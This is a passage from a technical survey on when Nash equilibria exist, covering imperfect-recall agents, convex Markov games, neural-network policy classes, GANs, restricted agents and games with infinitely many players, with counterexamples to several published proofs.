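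Fink remarks that the result also holds for countably many states if costs are bounded. The policy space is then an infinite product, so the proof requires Fan and Glicksberg's theorem instead of the finite-dimensional one that Fink cites. Also, v converges state by state, not uniformly. If the agents observe everything, the whole history can serve as the state, so the result covers policies that respond to the entire past.

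*Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (Takahashi, 1964) gives a closely related proof for compact action sets. It replaces discounting with a fixed positive lower bound on the probability that play stops at each step. Takahashi applies the fixed-point theorem to pairs made up of the agents' expected payoffs and their strategies, so one application yields both.

### Histories of probability zero

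Fink's method doesn't apply directly when agents have private information. An agent's expected payoff after a history depends on its beliefs about facts it has not seen, and these beliefs depend on the other agents' policies. If those policies give the history probability zero, the beliefs are undefined.

Xie and colleagues run into this problem in a second existence proof, for an *entropy-regularised* equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, an agent at each history plays every action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the payoff the agent expects from the action and the temperature α > 0 controls how random the choice is. The proof uses Schauder's fixed-point theorem, an infinite-dimensional version of Brouwer's, so these responses must vary continuously with the policies in the product topology.

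The responses are not continuous in general. Suppose agent 2 sees the result of a fair coin toss, and agent 1, which does not, earns 1 for guessing it. Consider two policies for agent 2, one that posts a message with probability δ after heads and never after tails, and another that does the same with heads and tails swapped. After agent 1 sees the message, Q for guessing heads is 1 under the first policy and 0 under the second. As δ goes to 0, both policies converge to "never post", so no value of Q at that limit can make Q continuous.

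The lemma meant to rule out such jumps compares two futures that start from the same hidden situation, so it doesn't account for the change in beliefs. The proof also shows continuity in the largest-difference metric but then relies on continuity in the product topology, where more sequences converge.

The existence theorem is nevertheless true, and a small change to the proof is enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does (1 − γ)Q, and the rule gives each of K actions a probability of at least exp(−1/((1 − γ)α))/K. For two actions, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, this is about 0.00002. Consider only policies that respect this lower bound:

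1. They form a convex set that is closed in the product topology and therefore compact, and the rule maps this set into itself.
2. Every history that the environment allows now has positive probability. Beliefs are ratios of polynomials with positive denominators, so they are continuous. At histories that the environment rules out, the policies can be fixed arbitrarily.
3. Given the beliefs, Q is continuous in the product topology because of discounting, as in the proof for payoffs.

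Schauder's theorem then applies.

The same lemma supports a claim by Xie and colleagues that, at high enough temperatures, the rule brings any two joint policies closer in the largest-difference metric and so has exactly one fixed point. This claim fails even with a lower bound on probabilities. Suppose agent 2, who has seen the coin, posts "yes" or "no" in every round until a randomly chosen round in which agent 1 must guess the coin. Under one policy, agent 2 posts each with probability ½. Under another, it posts "yes" with probability 0.51 after heads and 0.49 after tails. The policies are only 0.01 apart, but after 100 rounds of "yes" the odds of heads are even under the first and about 55 to 1 under the second. With a smaller difference, a longer run of "yes" has the same effect. So at any temperature, two policies can be so close that the responses to them after a long history are further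 apart than the policies are. The argument works if the agents have no private information, because their beliefs then do not depend on policies.

### An agent that forgets its own choice

Now let agent 1 choose left or right twice without remembering its first choice or even whether it has made one. It faces the same history both times, so its policy is a single probability x of left. Agent 2 does not see these choices and guesses left with probability y. Agent 1 receives 1 from agent 2 if its two choices agree and the guess is wrong, so its expected payoff is

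x²(1 − y) + (1 − x)²y.

Each agent's policies form a compact, convex interval, and the payoff is a polynomial and so continuous. But the game has no equilibrium in policies:

1. For any fixed y, the payoff is a parabola in x that opens upwards, because the coefficient of x² is (1 − y) + y = 1. Its maximum is at x = 0 or x = 1 and nowhere in between.
2. If x = 1, agent 2's only best reply is y = 1. Agent 1 then earns 0 and could earn 1 by switching to x = 0.
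3. If x = 0, agent 2's only best reply is y = 0, and agent 1 could earn 1 by switching to x = 1.

The premise that fails is convexity. When y = ½, agent 1's best replies are 0 and 1 but nothing in between.

Agent 1 can guarantee itself at most ¼, the maximum over x of the smaller of x² and (1 − x)², which it gets at x = ½. Agent 2 can hold agent 1 to ½, the minimum over y of the larger of y and 1 − y, by choosing y = ½. In an ε-equilibrium agent 1 would have to earn at least ½ − ε and at most ¼ + ε, so no ε-equilibrium exists for ε below ⅛.

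Suppose agent 1 can toss a coin before play and remember the result. If it plays left twice on heads and right twice on tails, it gets ½ on average whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 can hold it to ½ by guessing at random, so these two strategies form an equilibrium. One remembered bit therefore restores the existence of an equilibrium and doubles the payoff agent 1 can guarantee.

Giving agent 1 a clock, so that it knows which choice it is making, does not help. It can then use different probabilities a and b for the two choices, but it can guarantee itself only the smaller of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b). The product of these two numbers is a(1 − a)·b(1 − b), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most ¼. Agent 2 still can't hold agent 1 below ½, because for any y, either "always left" or "always right" earns at least ½.

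*Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives a counterexample of this kind. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes a variant, the "forgetful penalty shoot-out". A footballer picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before the kick. The shot succeeds only if the two choices agree, and the goalkeeper tries to guess the side.

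These games do have equilibria in mixed strategies, by Glicksberg's theorem. But a mixed strategy chooses a whole plan at random, so the second choice can depend on the first. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) objects that this requires memory the agent is supposed to lack.

### When forgetful agents have an equilibrium

In *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016) study two-player games in which players forget only their own actions. They show that such a game has an equilibrium in policies if and only if the same game with memory restored has an equilibrium in which each player acts identically at all histories that it cannot tell apart in the original game.

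The game with a clock illustrates the condition. With memory restored, agent 1's policy has three probabilities p, q and r, as before, and the game is worth ½ to it. To guarantee ½, it needs pq ≥ ½ and (1 − p)(1 − r) ≥ ½. The first inequality requires p ≥ ½ and the second p ≤ ½, so p must be ½, q must be 1 and r must be 0. This policy acts differently after left and after right, which a forgetful agent can't do, so the forgetful game has no equilibrium in policies.

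According to *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025), one can turn other forms of forgetting into forgetting one's own actions, unless an agent may meet the same history twice in one run of play.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that a forgetful agent's payoff can be any polynomial in the agents' action probabilities, and that deciding whether an equilibrium in policies exists is computationally hard, even for two-player zero-sum games in which one player has perfect recall. One tractable case is when each agent's payoff is concave in its own policy, meaning that the average of two policies never earns less than the average of their payoffs. Each agent's set of best replies is then convex, and the original argument works. Agent 1's payoff in the example does not meet this condition, because it is convex in x rather than concave. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares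 Hierarchies* (2025) develops methods for certifying concavity and connects imperfect-recall games to games with polynomial payoffs.

A single forgetful agent always has a best policy, because a continuous payoff on a compact set has a maximum. That policy can be better than every mixed strategy. In a version of the "absentminded driver" problem, a driver passes up to three exits, can't tell them apart, and earns 6 for leaving at the third and nothing otherwise. Each deterministic plan either leaves at the first exit or never leaves, so every mixed strategy earns 0. A driver who continues with probability c at each exit earns 6c²(1 − c), which is 8/9 at c = ⅔. So a forgetful agent in a mixed-strategy equilibrium may still gain by switching to a policy.

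One can also weaken the definition of equilibrium. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018), Lambert, Marple and Shoham treat the agent's decisions as if separate selves made them, each taking the others' behaviour as given. They prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. In the game with a clock, one such equilibrium is a = b = y = ½. Changing a alone or b alone leaves the payoff at ¼, but changing both to 1 would raise it to ½.

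An agent that faces the same history twice can suppose that a change in its behaviour affects only its present choice, as causal decision theory recommends, or its choice on every visit, as evidential decision theory recommends. Without a clock, x = y = ½ is an equilibrium on the causal view, but on the evidential view agent 1 would prefer x = 1, and the game has no equilibrium.

### Bounded context windows

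Agents with bounded context windows lack perfect recall, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's own earlier decisions can drop out of the window. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) models such agents by letting their behaviour depend only on the last κ joint actions.

In the games Fink studied, forgetting is harmless if the window always shows the current state. Agents in the equilibrium respond only to the current state, and none could gain by deviating even if it remembered everything. Forgetting causes problems when something that has left the window still affects payoffs, as agent 1's first choice does in the guessing game. For example, an agent may commit at random to one of two suppliers and later have to act consistently with that commitment after it has left the window. Keeping a one-line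 note of the commitment in the window solves the problem.

Designers sometimes build agents to forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a driving assistant that may not store information about the person it assists, and notes that the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em poker used models of the game in which players forget unimportant details. *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes that language-model agents commit to forgetting what they learn in a negotiation, using secure hardware to make the commitment credible, and argues that this can give better results than perfect recall. Kuhn's theorem does not cover such agents, so an existence proof for them needs another argument.

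### Convex Markov games

Some agents have goals that are not sums of rewards over time, such as visiting all states equally often or imitating recorded behaviour. In *Convex Markov Games*, Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025) model such agents in games with finitely many states and actions, discounting, and policies that depend on the current state. Each agent's payoff is a concave function of its *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state.

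Given the other agents' policies, the occupancy measures an agent can achieve form a convex set, and so do the best ones. But the corresponding policies need not form a convex set, as in the game with two choices. Fink's method does not apply either, because the best action in one state now depends on how the agent behaves in the others, and no function v summarises the future. Glicksberg's theorem gives an equilibrium in which agents randomise over whole policies, but a learning system would have to represent a probability distribution over a continuum of policies.

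Gemp and colleagues therefore use a 1952 theorem by Debreu and a more recent one by Kosowsky, both of which require less than convexity. Under some further conditions, it is enough for each set of best replies to be *contractible*, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. The three-edge path in the game with two choices is contractible because every point can slide along it to one end.

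The proof has a weak step, because upper hemicontinuity (a form of continuity for set-valued maps) does not preserve contractibility in general. For example, a continuous map can wrap an interval around a circle, which is not contractible. The best occupancy measures form a convex and hence contractible set. Gemp and colleagues conclude that the best policies also form a contractible set because the map from measures to policies is upper hemicontinuous.

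The result can still be proved with Eilenberg and Montgomery's 1946 fixed-point theorem, which requires only that the set of best policies have no holes of any dimension, in the sense of algebraic topology. Policies with the same occupancy measure differ only at states the agent never reaches, where anything is allowed, so they form a convex set. The Vietoris–Begle theorem then implies that the set of all best policies has no holes.

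*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a simpler proof that also allows an agent's payoff to depend on the other agents' occupancy measures. The proof assumes that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

1. Each occupancy measure then corresponds to exactly one policy, and the correspondence is smooth.
2. Suppose an agent's policy is not a best reply. Moving its occupancy measure slightly towards a better one raises the payoff at a positive rate, because the payoff is concave. The matching small change of policy does the same. So if no small change of policy helps, no large change does.
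3. Consider the map that moves every agent's policy a short way in the direction in which its payoff rises fastest and then returns it to the nearest valid policy. This map is continuous on a compact, convex, finite-dimensional set, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point.
4. At the fixed point no small change helps any agent, and by step 2 it is an equilibrium.

Barakat and colleagues also conclude that these games have Markov perfect equilibria because, they argue, the equilibrium does not depend on the starting distribution. This conclusion does not hold in general if a Markov perfect equilibrium must be an equilibrium from every starting state. Suppose a single agent with discount factor γ = ½ chooses at each step which of two states to occupy next, and wants to spend exactly half its discounted time in each. The first step carries half the total weight, so an agent starting in state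 1 must move to state 2 and stay there, while an agent starting in state 2 must move to state 1 and stay there. No policy that depends only on the current state does both.

Step 2 also fails for the forgetful agent. In the guessing game without a clock, the map in step 3 has a fixed point at x = y = ½, where the derivative of the payoff with respect to x is zero. This fixed point is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 earns ¼ there and would earn ½ by switching to x = 1.

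## Policies that neural networks can represent

The space of all policies is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, but a neural network of fixed size can represent only the policies that some setting of its finitely many weights produces. A subset of the policy space is compact only if it is closed (contains its own limits), and Kakutani's theorem also requires convexity. The policies of a fixed-size network usually form a set that is neither closed nor convex. Limiting the size of the weights makes this set closed but does not make it convex.

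### The functions that one architecture can compute

A network passes its input through several layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and adds constants. Every layer but the last then applies a fixed function, the *activation*, to each result. A common activation is the *ReLU*, max(0, t). *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2020) studies the set of all functions that a network with a fixed number and size of layers can compute as its weights and constants vary.

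They prove that this set is not convex unless the activation is a polynomial, which none of the usual activations is. For example, a network with one hidden ReLU unit can compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), but not their average, |x|/2, because the network's output is always flat on one side of its kink and |x|/2 slopes on both sides. For ReLU, sigmoid and several other activations, the set stays non-convex even if one adds every function within a distance r of it, however large r is.

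Whether the set is closed depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the average difference over all inputs (an Lᵖ norm with finite p), the set is not closed for any activation in common use. If distance is the largest difference at any input, the set is not closed for common activations other than ReLU and its close variant, parametric ReLU. Petersen and colleagues prove that the set is closed for these two when the network has one hidden layer, and conjecture the same for deeper networks.

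Two ReLU units are enough to show the problem. Let

fₙ(x) = ReLU(nx + 1) − ReLU(nx).

The function fₙ is 0 up to x = −1/n, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0, and stays at 1. As n grows, fₙ converges at each x to the step function that is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise, and the area between the two, 1/(2n), shrinks to zero. But no ReLU network computes the step, because every ReLU network is continuous. The sequence does not converge if distance is measured by the largest difference between two functions, since fₙ and f₂ₙ differ by ½ at x = −1/(2n) for every n.

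So even a single agent may have no best network. Suppose an agent sees a number x, uniform between −1 and 1, and earns 1 if it plays A when x is at least 0 or B when x is negative. If it plays A with probability fₙ(x), it errs with probability 1/(4n). Increasing n always makes errors less likely, but no network eliminates them. Petersen and colleagues prove more generally that if a target function has no best approximation in the set, the weights of ever better approximations must grow without limit.

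Bounding the weights removes this difficulty. The settings in which no weight exceeds a fixed limit in absolute value form a closed and bounded set in finitely many dimensions, which is compact. The network's output varies continuously with its weights, and continuous maps preserve compactness, so the policies the network can represent with these weights also form a compact set. This holds in the product topology even for an agent with infinitely many histories, because the action probabilities at each history vary continuously with the weights. The proof does not need Tychonoff's theorem.

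Bounding the weights also prevents a discontinuity that can arise with continuous observations. If two agents see the same number x and both play its nth binary digit, their expected payoffs jump in the limit as n grows. A network of fixed size with bounded weights cannot play the nth digit for large n, because the bounds limit how fast its output can change with x. When the weights of such networks converge, their action probabilities converge at every x, and so do expected payoffs.

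### Softmax outputs and the prisoner's dilemma

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two agents each cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. An agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium, both defect with certainty.

Networks usually produce probabilities with a *softmax*. The network outputs a number for each action, called its *logit*, and the action's probability is proportional to e raised to that number. In the prisoner's dilemma, the probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + eᵍ), where g is the logit for defecting minus the logit for cooperating. This probability is positive for every finite g, so no network defects with certainty. A larger g always earns more, so the game between two softmax networks has no equilibrium. It does have an approximate equilibrium for every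 positive ε, unlike the largest-integer game.

If each logit is limited to the range from −5 to 5, the largest possible g is 10, and the game has an equilibrium in which both agents use g = 10. Each cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.000045. The limit restores compactness, but it also changes the answer, which now depends on the limit. With logits between −3 and 3, the probability of cooperation would be about 0.0025.

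The change is tiny here because there are only two actions. In a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the same limits on its logits, a token's probability is highest when its logit is 5 and all others are −5. That probability is 1/(1 + 99,999e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.18, so an agent that needed to write one particular token would fail more than 80% of the time.

The bounded game can also change if an agent's weights affect another agent's behaviour. In a model from *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), each of two agents has one parameter θ between −B and B. Agent 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and agent 2 with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and γ measures how strongly each agent responds to the other's parameter. Each agent learns by repeatedly moving its own parameter in the direction that raises its own payoff. With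 γ = 0, both parameters end at −B, where the agents defect as often as the limits allow. If the agents start near θ = 0, they move towards cooperation when γ is above a threshold, which is 3/7 for the payoffs above. With γ = 1, both agents cooperate with the same probability p = σ(θ₁ + θ₂), and each earns 1 + 3p − p², which rises with p. The only equilibrium is then θ₁ = θ₂ = B, where p is about 0.99995 if B is 5.

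### Distributions over networks

If the weights are bounded, the first two premises of the existence argument hold. The strategies are now settings of the weights, which form a compact and convex set, and discounted payoffs vary continuously with them. Kakutani's theorem also needs each agent's best settings to form a convex set. They do if the payoff is *quasi-concave* in the agent's own weights, meaning that any weighted average of two settings has at least the payoff of the worse one. Todorov and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under that condition. It holds in the prisoner's dilemma if the weights are the logits themselves, because the payoff rises with g.

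Adding a layer can make the set of best weights non-convex. Let g = ab, where a and b are weights between −3 and 3. The best settings are (3, 3) and (−3, −3), which both give g = 9. Their average is (0, 0), which gives g = 0, so the agent cooperates half the time. The same happens in larger networks. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the original weights with the swapped ones usually changes it.

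This game still has equilibria, such as both agents at (3, 3). It also has a misleading resting point at a = b = 0, where the payoff has zero slope in every direction and gradient-based learning can stall. Barakat and colleagues' proof that such resting points are equilibria does not carry over to weights, because it relies on each agent being able to move freely through the full set of policies.

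Other games have no equilibrium in which each agent uses a single setting of its weights. The guessing game with the forgetful agent still has none if a network with bounded logits sets that agent's probability. Glicksberg's theorem does apply, and it gives an equilibrium in which each agent draws its weights at random before play. This equilibrium holds only for the given architecture, since an agent might still gain by switching to a larger network.

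*DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this theorem to two models that train each other to reason about images. A Challenger writes one true claim about an image and one slightly altered false claim, and a Solver judges both. The paper justifies compactness by citing weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each step. Together they can bound the weights. If each step shrinks the weights by a factor 1 − ηλ and then changes them by at most ηc, where η is the step size, their overall size cannot grow past c/λ, which is 100 for c = 1 and λ = 0.01.

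The theorem's equilibrium consists of a distribution over Challengers and another over Solvers, but training produces one network of each kind. The theorem doesn't imply that this pair is an equilibrium, or that any pair of single networks is. It is therefore weak support for Qiu and colleagues' inference that their method is a stable framework for learning "rather than uncontrolled self-play".

### Generative adversarial networks

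Researchers had met this problem earlier with *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which two networks play a zero-sum game. A generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images, and a discriminator scores samples to tell them from real data. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes a GAN as an infinite game over the networks' weights, and notes that researchers had turned to *local* equilibria, where neither network gains by changing its weights slightly.

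Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that a GAN can lack even a local equilibrium. If the generator can reproduce the data exactly, an equilibrium exists in which the discriminator gives every sample the same score. Real generators often can't, because designers restrict their weights to keep training stable. In one of the paper's examples, the data are normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation above 1, say 2. The generator outputs wz + u, where z is a standard normal random number and w lies between −1 and 1. The discriminator may use any function D whose slope stays between −1 and 1. It tries to maximize the average of D over the data minus the average of D over the generator's samples, and the generator tries to minimize the same quantity.

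1. In an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the generator must do as well as possible against a discriminator that responds optimally. This requires w = ±1 and u = 0, which brings its samples as close to the data as they can get.
2. The discriminator's only best reply is then D(x) = |x|, up to a constant, because real data tend to lie further from 0.
3. Against that discriminator, the generator gains by moving its samples away from 0. Their average score is 0.80 with u = 0 and 3.00 with u = 3.

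So no equilibrium exists, even if u is limited to a bounded range around 0. If the data are instead narrower than anything the generator can produce, the best discriminator is −|x|. The generator then does best at u = 0, so an equilibrium exists even though the generator cannot match the data.

The example has an equilibrium if the players can randomise over their networks' weights. In this equilibrium, the discriminator is constant, and the generator fixes w = 1 and draws u from a normal distribution with variance 3, so that z + u is normal with variance 4, like the data.

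Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested trained GANs. They trained three standard types on two sets of images for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective. In all six cases the objective improved quickly while the images deteriorated, so training had succeeded without reaching an equilibrium. They propose using a *proximal equilibrium* instead, in which the discriminator may partly adjust to any change in the generator, with a penalty that grows with the size of the adjustment. For Wasserstein GANs, the type in the example, they prove that the best generator is part of such an equilibrium. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) adds that a finite number of training samples can also leave a GAN without an equilibrium.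 According to the paper, why training gives good results at points that are not equilibria is an open problem.

### One larger network in place of a mixture

A distribution over networks is awkward to train and store. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, prove that one larger network can sometimes take its place. They consider two-player zero-sum games in which the payoff is linear in each player's *model*, meaning the function that a discriminator computes or the distribution of samples that a generator produces. It need not be well behaved in the weights, but it must not change too steeply with them, and no weight may exceed R in size. The argument has three steps:

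1. Let each player use any weighted average of its models. These averages form convex sets, so Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 gives the game a value and an equilibrium.
2. Replace each average by an equal-weight average of K models drawn from it at random. If K is large enough, some draw comes within ε of the value against every opponent. The required K is proportional to D²d/ε², up to a logarithm, where D is the range over which the payoff can vary and d is the opponent's number of weights.
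3. Put the K networks side by side inside one large network. To average functions, the last layer simply takes the average, which is exact. To mix distributions, let a single random number between 0 and 1 feed the network, cut that interval into K pieces, and let each piece drive one of the small networks.

The last step again requires a step function, but a ReLU network can only ramp from one piece to the next, with a steepness that depends on R. The resulting distribution is therefore off by up to 1/R. The proof covers only ReLU generators with one random input and outputs between 0 and 1.

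The theorem gives a pair of networks with p weights each. When the opponents may use only smaller networks, the best payoffs they can get against this pair are within ε + 2L/R of each other, where L measures how steeply the payoff changes with the models. The opponents' permitted size grows like ε√p, again up to a logarithm. Ignoring constants, a guarantee with ε = 0.1 against opponents with 1,000 weights requires p to be about 100 million. An opponent with all p weights may gain more, so the theorem does not establish an equilibrium among networks of equal size.

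The result is consistent with the non-convexity that Petersen and colleagues found, because the average of K networks needs K times as many weights. Gidel and colleagues also trained small networks on a continuous version of a game in which two commanders divide their forces among three battlefields. The trained players became steadily harder to exploit, even though their networks had 16 random inputs and fell outside the theorem.

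In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) study zero-sum games in which each player's loss is strongly convex in its network's outputs and the interaction between the players is linear in each network's outputs. The networks have one hidden layer and random starting weights, and the players take turns making gradient steps. If the hidden layers are wide enough, this training reaches an ε-equilibrium with high probability for any positive ε, without any limit on the weights.

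The proof shows that the weights stay within a bounded region around their starting point. In that region, the network can still move its outputs on the training inputs in any direction, so the underlying game keeps its convex structure. The width must grow like n³/d, where n is the number of training samples and d is the dimension of the inputs. For 1,000 samples of dimension 100, that is about 10 million units, ignoring constants. The guarantee applies to networks with ample capacity for their data, whereas the GANs of Farnia and Ozdaglar lack an equilibrium because the generator's capacity is too small.

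### Agents restricted to some policies

Bowling and Veloso (2004), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, study whether equilibria exist when agents' policies are limited, without reference to neural networks. They confine each agent to a compact set of policies in a game with finitely many states. They call a choice of one policy per agent a *restricted equilibrium* if no agent gains by switching to another policy in its own set. If the game has one state and the sets are convex, a restricted equilibrium exists.

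With several states, convex policy sets do not guarantee an equilibrium. In one counterexample, two agents play a zero-sum game with three states, and each must use the same action probabilities in all three. Averaging two such policies gives another, so each agent's policy set is convex. One agent's choice in the initial state decides which of two small games comes next. When its opponent randomises evenly, this agent does best by always playing one action or always playing the other, and any mixture of the two does worse. Its best replies do not form a convex set, and no equilibrium exists among the restricted policies. The restriction has the same effect as the forgetful agent's lapse of memory, although neither agent here forgets anything.

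An equilibrium does exist under discounting if the restrictions are *statewise convex*. This means that each state has its own convex set of permitted action probabilities, and the agent can choose from each set independently of the others. One policy can then be best from every state at once, and the proof works much like Fink's. Three kinds of restriction qualify:

- Kuba and colleagues require every action to have at least a small fixed probability in every state.
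- A table with a separate set of logits for each state, all between −5 and 5, allows exactly those probabilities in which no action is more than e¹⁰ times as likely as another. These are linear conditions, so the set is convex.
- Robots in a building may follow fixed routines in the corridors and choose freely only when all of them have reached an intersection.

A network that shares its weights across states does not give a statewise convex set of policies, because changing a weight to alter behaviour in one state also alters it in others. Bowling and Veloso note that most restrictions that make learning feasible in large problems have this feature. They prove that convexity is enough for an equilibrium to exist if the agents' actions do not affect which state comes next, as with instruments on a space probe that follows a fixed path. If one agent alone controls the state, its restrictions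 must be statewise convex, but the others' need only be convex.

Networks with bounded weights most easily meet the condition of another of their theorems, on teams. If all agents share one payoff, their sets of policies need only be compact, because a best joint policy then exists and no agent can improve on it. That policy may still earn little if the designer restricts the agents further, for example by making them share weights. Kuba and colleagues consider an even number n of agents that each play 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all play one action and the second half all play the other, and 0 otherwise. Agents with separate weights can always earn 1. If they share weights, they all play 1 with the same probability, and the team can earn at most 2/2ⁿ on average, which is about 0.002 for ten agents.

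### Greedy decoding

A language model can choose its next token by *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token, instead of sampling from the softmax probabilities. Greedy decoding is the limit of sampling as the *temperature* T, the number by which the model divides its logits before the softmax, falls to 0. If the first of two tokens has a logit g higher than the second, the model samples it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)), which approaches a step function of g as T falls to 0. Under greedy decoding, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can therefore switch the agent's action and make payoffs jump, even if the weights are bounded.

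In the prisoner's dilemma, there is no equilibrium under sampling, but there is one under greedy decoding, because any network with a higher logit for defecting then defects with certainty. In rock-paper-scissors, sampling with equal logits gives the equilibrium, and greedy decoding removes it. Bowling and Veloso point out that none of the nine pairs of deterministic choices is an equilibrium.

Agents can still have an equilibrium in distributions over networks. If the context window is bounded, there are finitely many possible inputs, so greedy networks can represent only finitely many policies, however many settings the weights have. Nash's theorem then applies to those policies, even though a greedy network's policy can jump as its weights change.

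When observations are continuous, averaging over them removes most of the jumps in payoff. Suppose an agent sees x, uniform between −1 and 1, and plays A if wx + b is positive and B otherwise. A small change in w or b affects its choice only for x near the threshold, so the expected payoff is continuous in the weights except at w = b = 0, where a tiny change in b can switch the action at every x. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change the policy, so we can restrict the weights to the circle w² + b² = 1. This loses no policies, because w = b = 0 always plays B, and so does w = 0, b = −1. The circle is compact and payoffs are continuous on it, so by Glicksberg's theorem finitely many such agents have an equilibrium in which each draws its weights from a distribution on the circle, even if they all see the same x.

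## Infinitely many agents

Glicksberg's theorem assumes finitely many agents. With infinitely many, the space of joint strategies is an infinite product even if each agent acts only once and has only two actions. This product is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, and an equilibrium exists if payoffs are continuous in the product topology. This condition is restrictive because it makes each agent's payoff depend almost entirely on finitely many others. Drivers and traders instead respond to the average behavior of a whole population, so their equilibria require a different model.

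### The theorem and its proof

A game with any number of agents has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each agent's action set is compact and each agent's payoff is continuous in the product topology on joint actions. Peleg proved this in 1969 for finite action sets, and Salonen's *On the existence of Nash equilibria in large games* (2009) proved it for compact metric ones. Khan and colleagues extended it to all compact Hausdorff action sets, as a corollary of their theorem on finitely additive strategies.

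When each agent has finitely many actions, Nash's theorem and compactness are enough for a proof:

1. Fix an agent i and a tolerance ε. Around any joint choice of actions, continuity gives a neighbourhood that restricts only finitely many agents and in which i's payoff varies by less than ε. By Tychonoff's theorem the joint choices form a compact set, so finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. Together they restrict only a finite set F of agents. The agents outside F can therefore change i's payoff by less than ε, whatever they do.
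2. So i's expected payoff is within ε of a polynomial in the action probabilities of the agents in F. Since this is true for every ε, the expected payoff is continuous in the agents' mixed strategies.
3. For any finite group J of agents, let E(J) be the set of joint mixed strategies in which every member of J plays a best reply. This set is not empty. If we fix everyone else's strategies, the members of J face a finite game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. By step 2, E(J) also contains its own limits.
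4. Any finitely many of these sets have a point in common, because E(J) and E(K) both contain E(J ∪ K).
5. By Tychonoff's theorem the joint mixed strategies form a compact set, so all the sets E(J) have a point in common. At that point every agent plays a best reply.

If the action sets are infinite but compact, Glicksberg's theorem replaces Nash's in step 3. If there are only countably many agents with finitely many actions each, the diagonal argument can replace Tychonoff's theorem.

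Step 1 shows how strict the continuity condition is. A payoff that depends only on ten neighbours in a network is continuous. So is the sum of 1/2ʲ over all agents j that pick 1, because the agents after the tenth contribute less than 0.001 in total. But the share of agents that pick 1 is not continuous. If the first n agents pick 1 and the rest pick 0, the share is 0 for every n. As n grows, these choices converge to everyone picking 1, where the share is 1.

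The payoff 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of agents that pick 1, is not continuous in the product topology. *Symmetry, equilibria, and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players* (Rachmilevitch, 2013) gives it as an example of a continuous payoff. If only agent n picks 1, the payoff is ½ for every n, but as n grows these choices converge to the one where nobody picks 1, and the payoff there is 1.

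### Peleg's counterexample

Peleg also showed that an equilibrium may not exist without continuity. In his example, agents 1, 2, 3, … each pick 0 or 1. Each agent earns the number it picked if finitely many agents pick 1, and minus the number it picked if infinitely many do. No single agent can change whether the number of 1s is finite, so each wants to pick 1 if it is finite and 0 if it is infinite. If all agents did so, a finite number of 1s would become infinite, and an infinite number would become zero.

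Randomising does not help. Let pᵢ be the probability that agent i picks 1.

1. Suppose the sum p₁ + p₂ + … is finite. The sum is the expected number of agents that pick 1, so that number is finite with probability 1. (This is the first Borel–Cantelli lemma.) Every agent's only best reply is then to pick 1 for certain, so in an equilibrium every pᵢ would be 1 and the sum would be infinite.
2. Suppose the sum is infinite. Since the agents randomise independently, the probability that none of the agents from n to m picks 1 is (1 − pₙ)…(1 − pₘ). This is at most e raised to the power −(pₙ + … + pₘ), which shrinks to zero as m grows. So with probability 1 some agent after any given n picks 1, which means that infinitely many agents do. (This is the second Borel–Cantelli lemma.) Every agent's only best reply is then to pick 0, so every pᵢ would be 0 and the sum would be 0.

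The agents' strategies form a compact, convex set and their best replies are convex, so only continuity fails. If the first n agents pick 1 and the rest pick 0, agent 1 earns 1 for every n, but −1 in the limit, where everyone picks 1.

Rachmilevitch adds that the game has no ε-equilibrium for small ε. That is true only under a stricter definition, in which every action an agent ever uses must earn within ε of its best possible payoff. Under the usual definition, the game has an ε-equilibrium in which every agent picks 1 with probability ε. Infinitely many agents then pick 1, so each agent earns −ε on average and could gain only ε by always picking 0.

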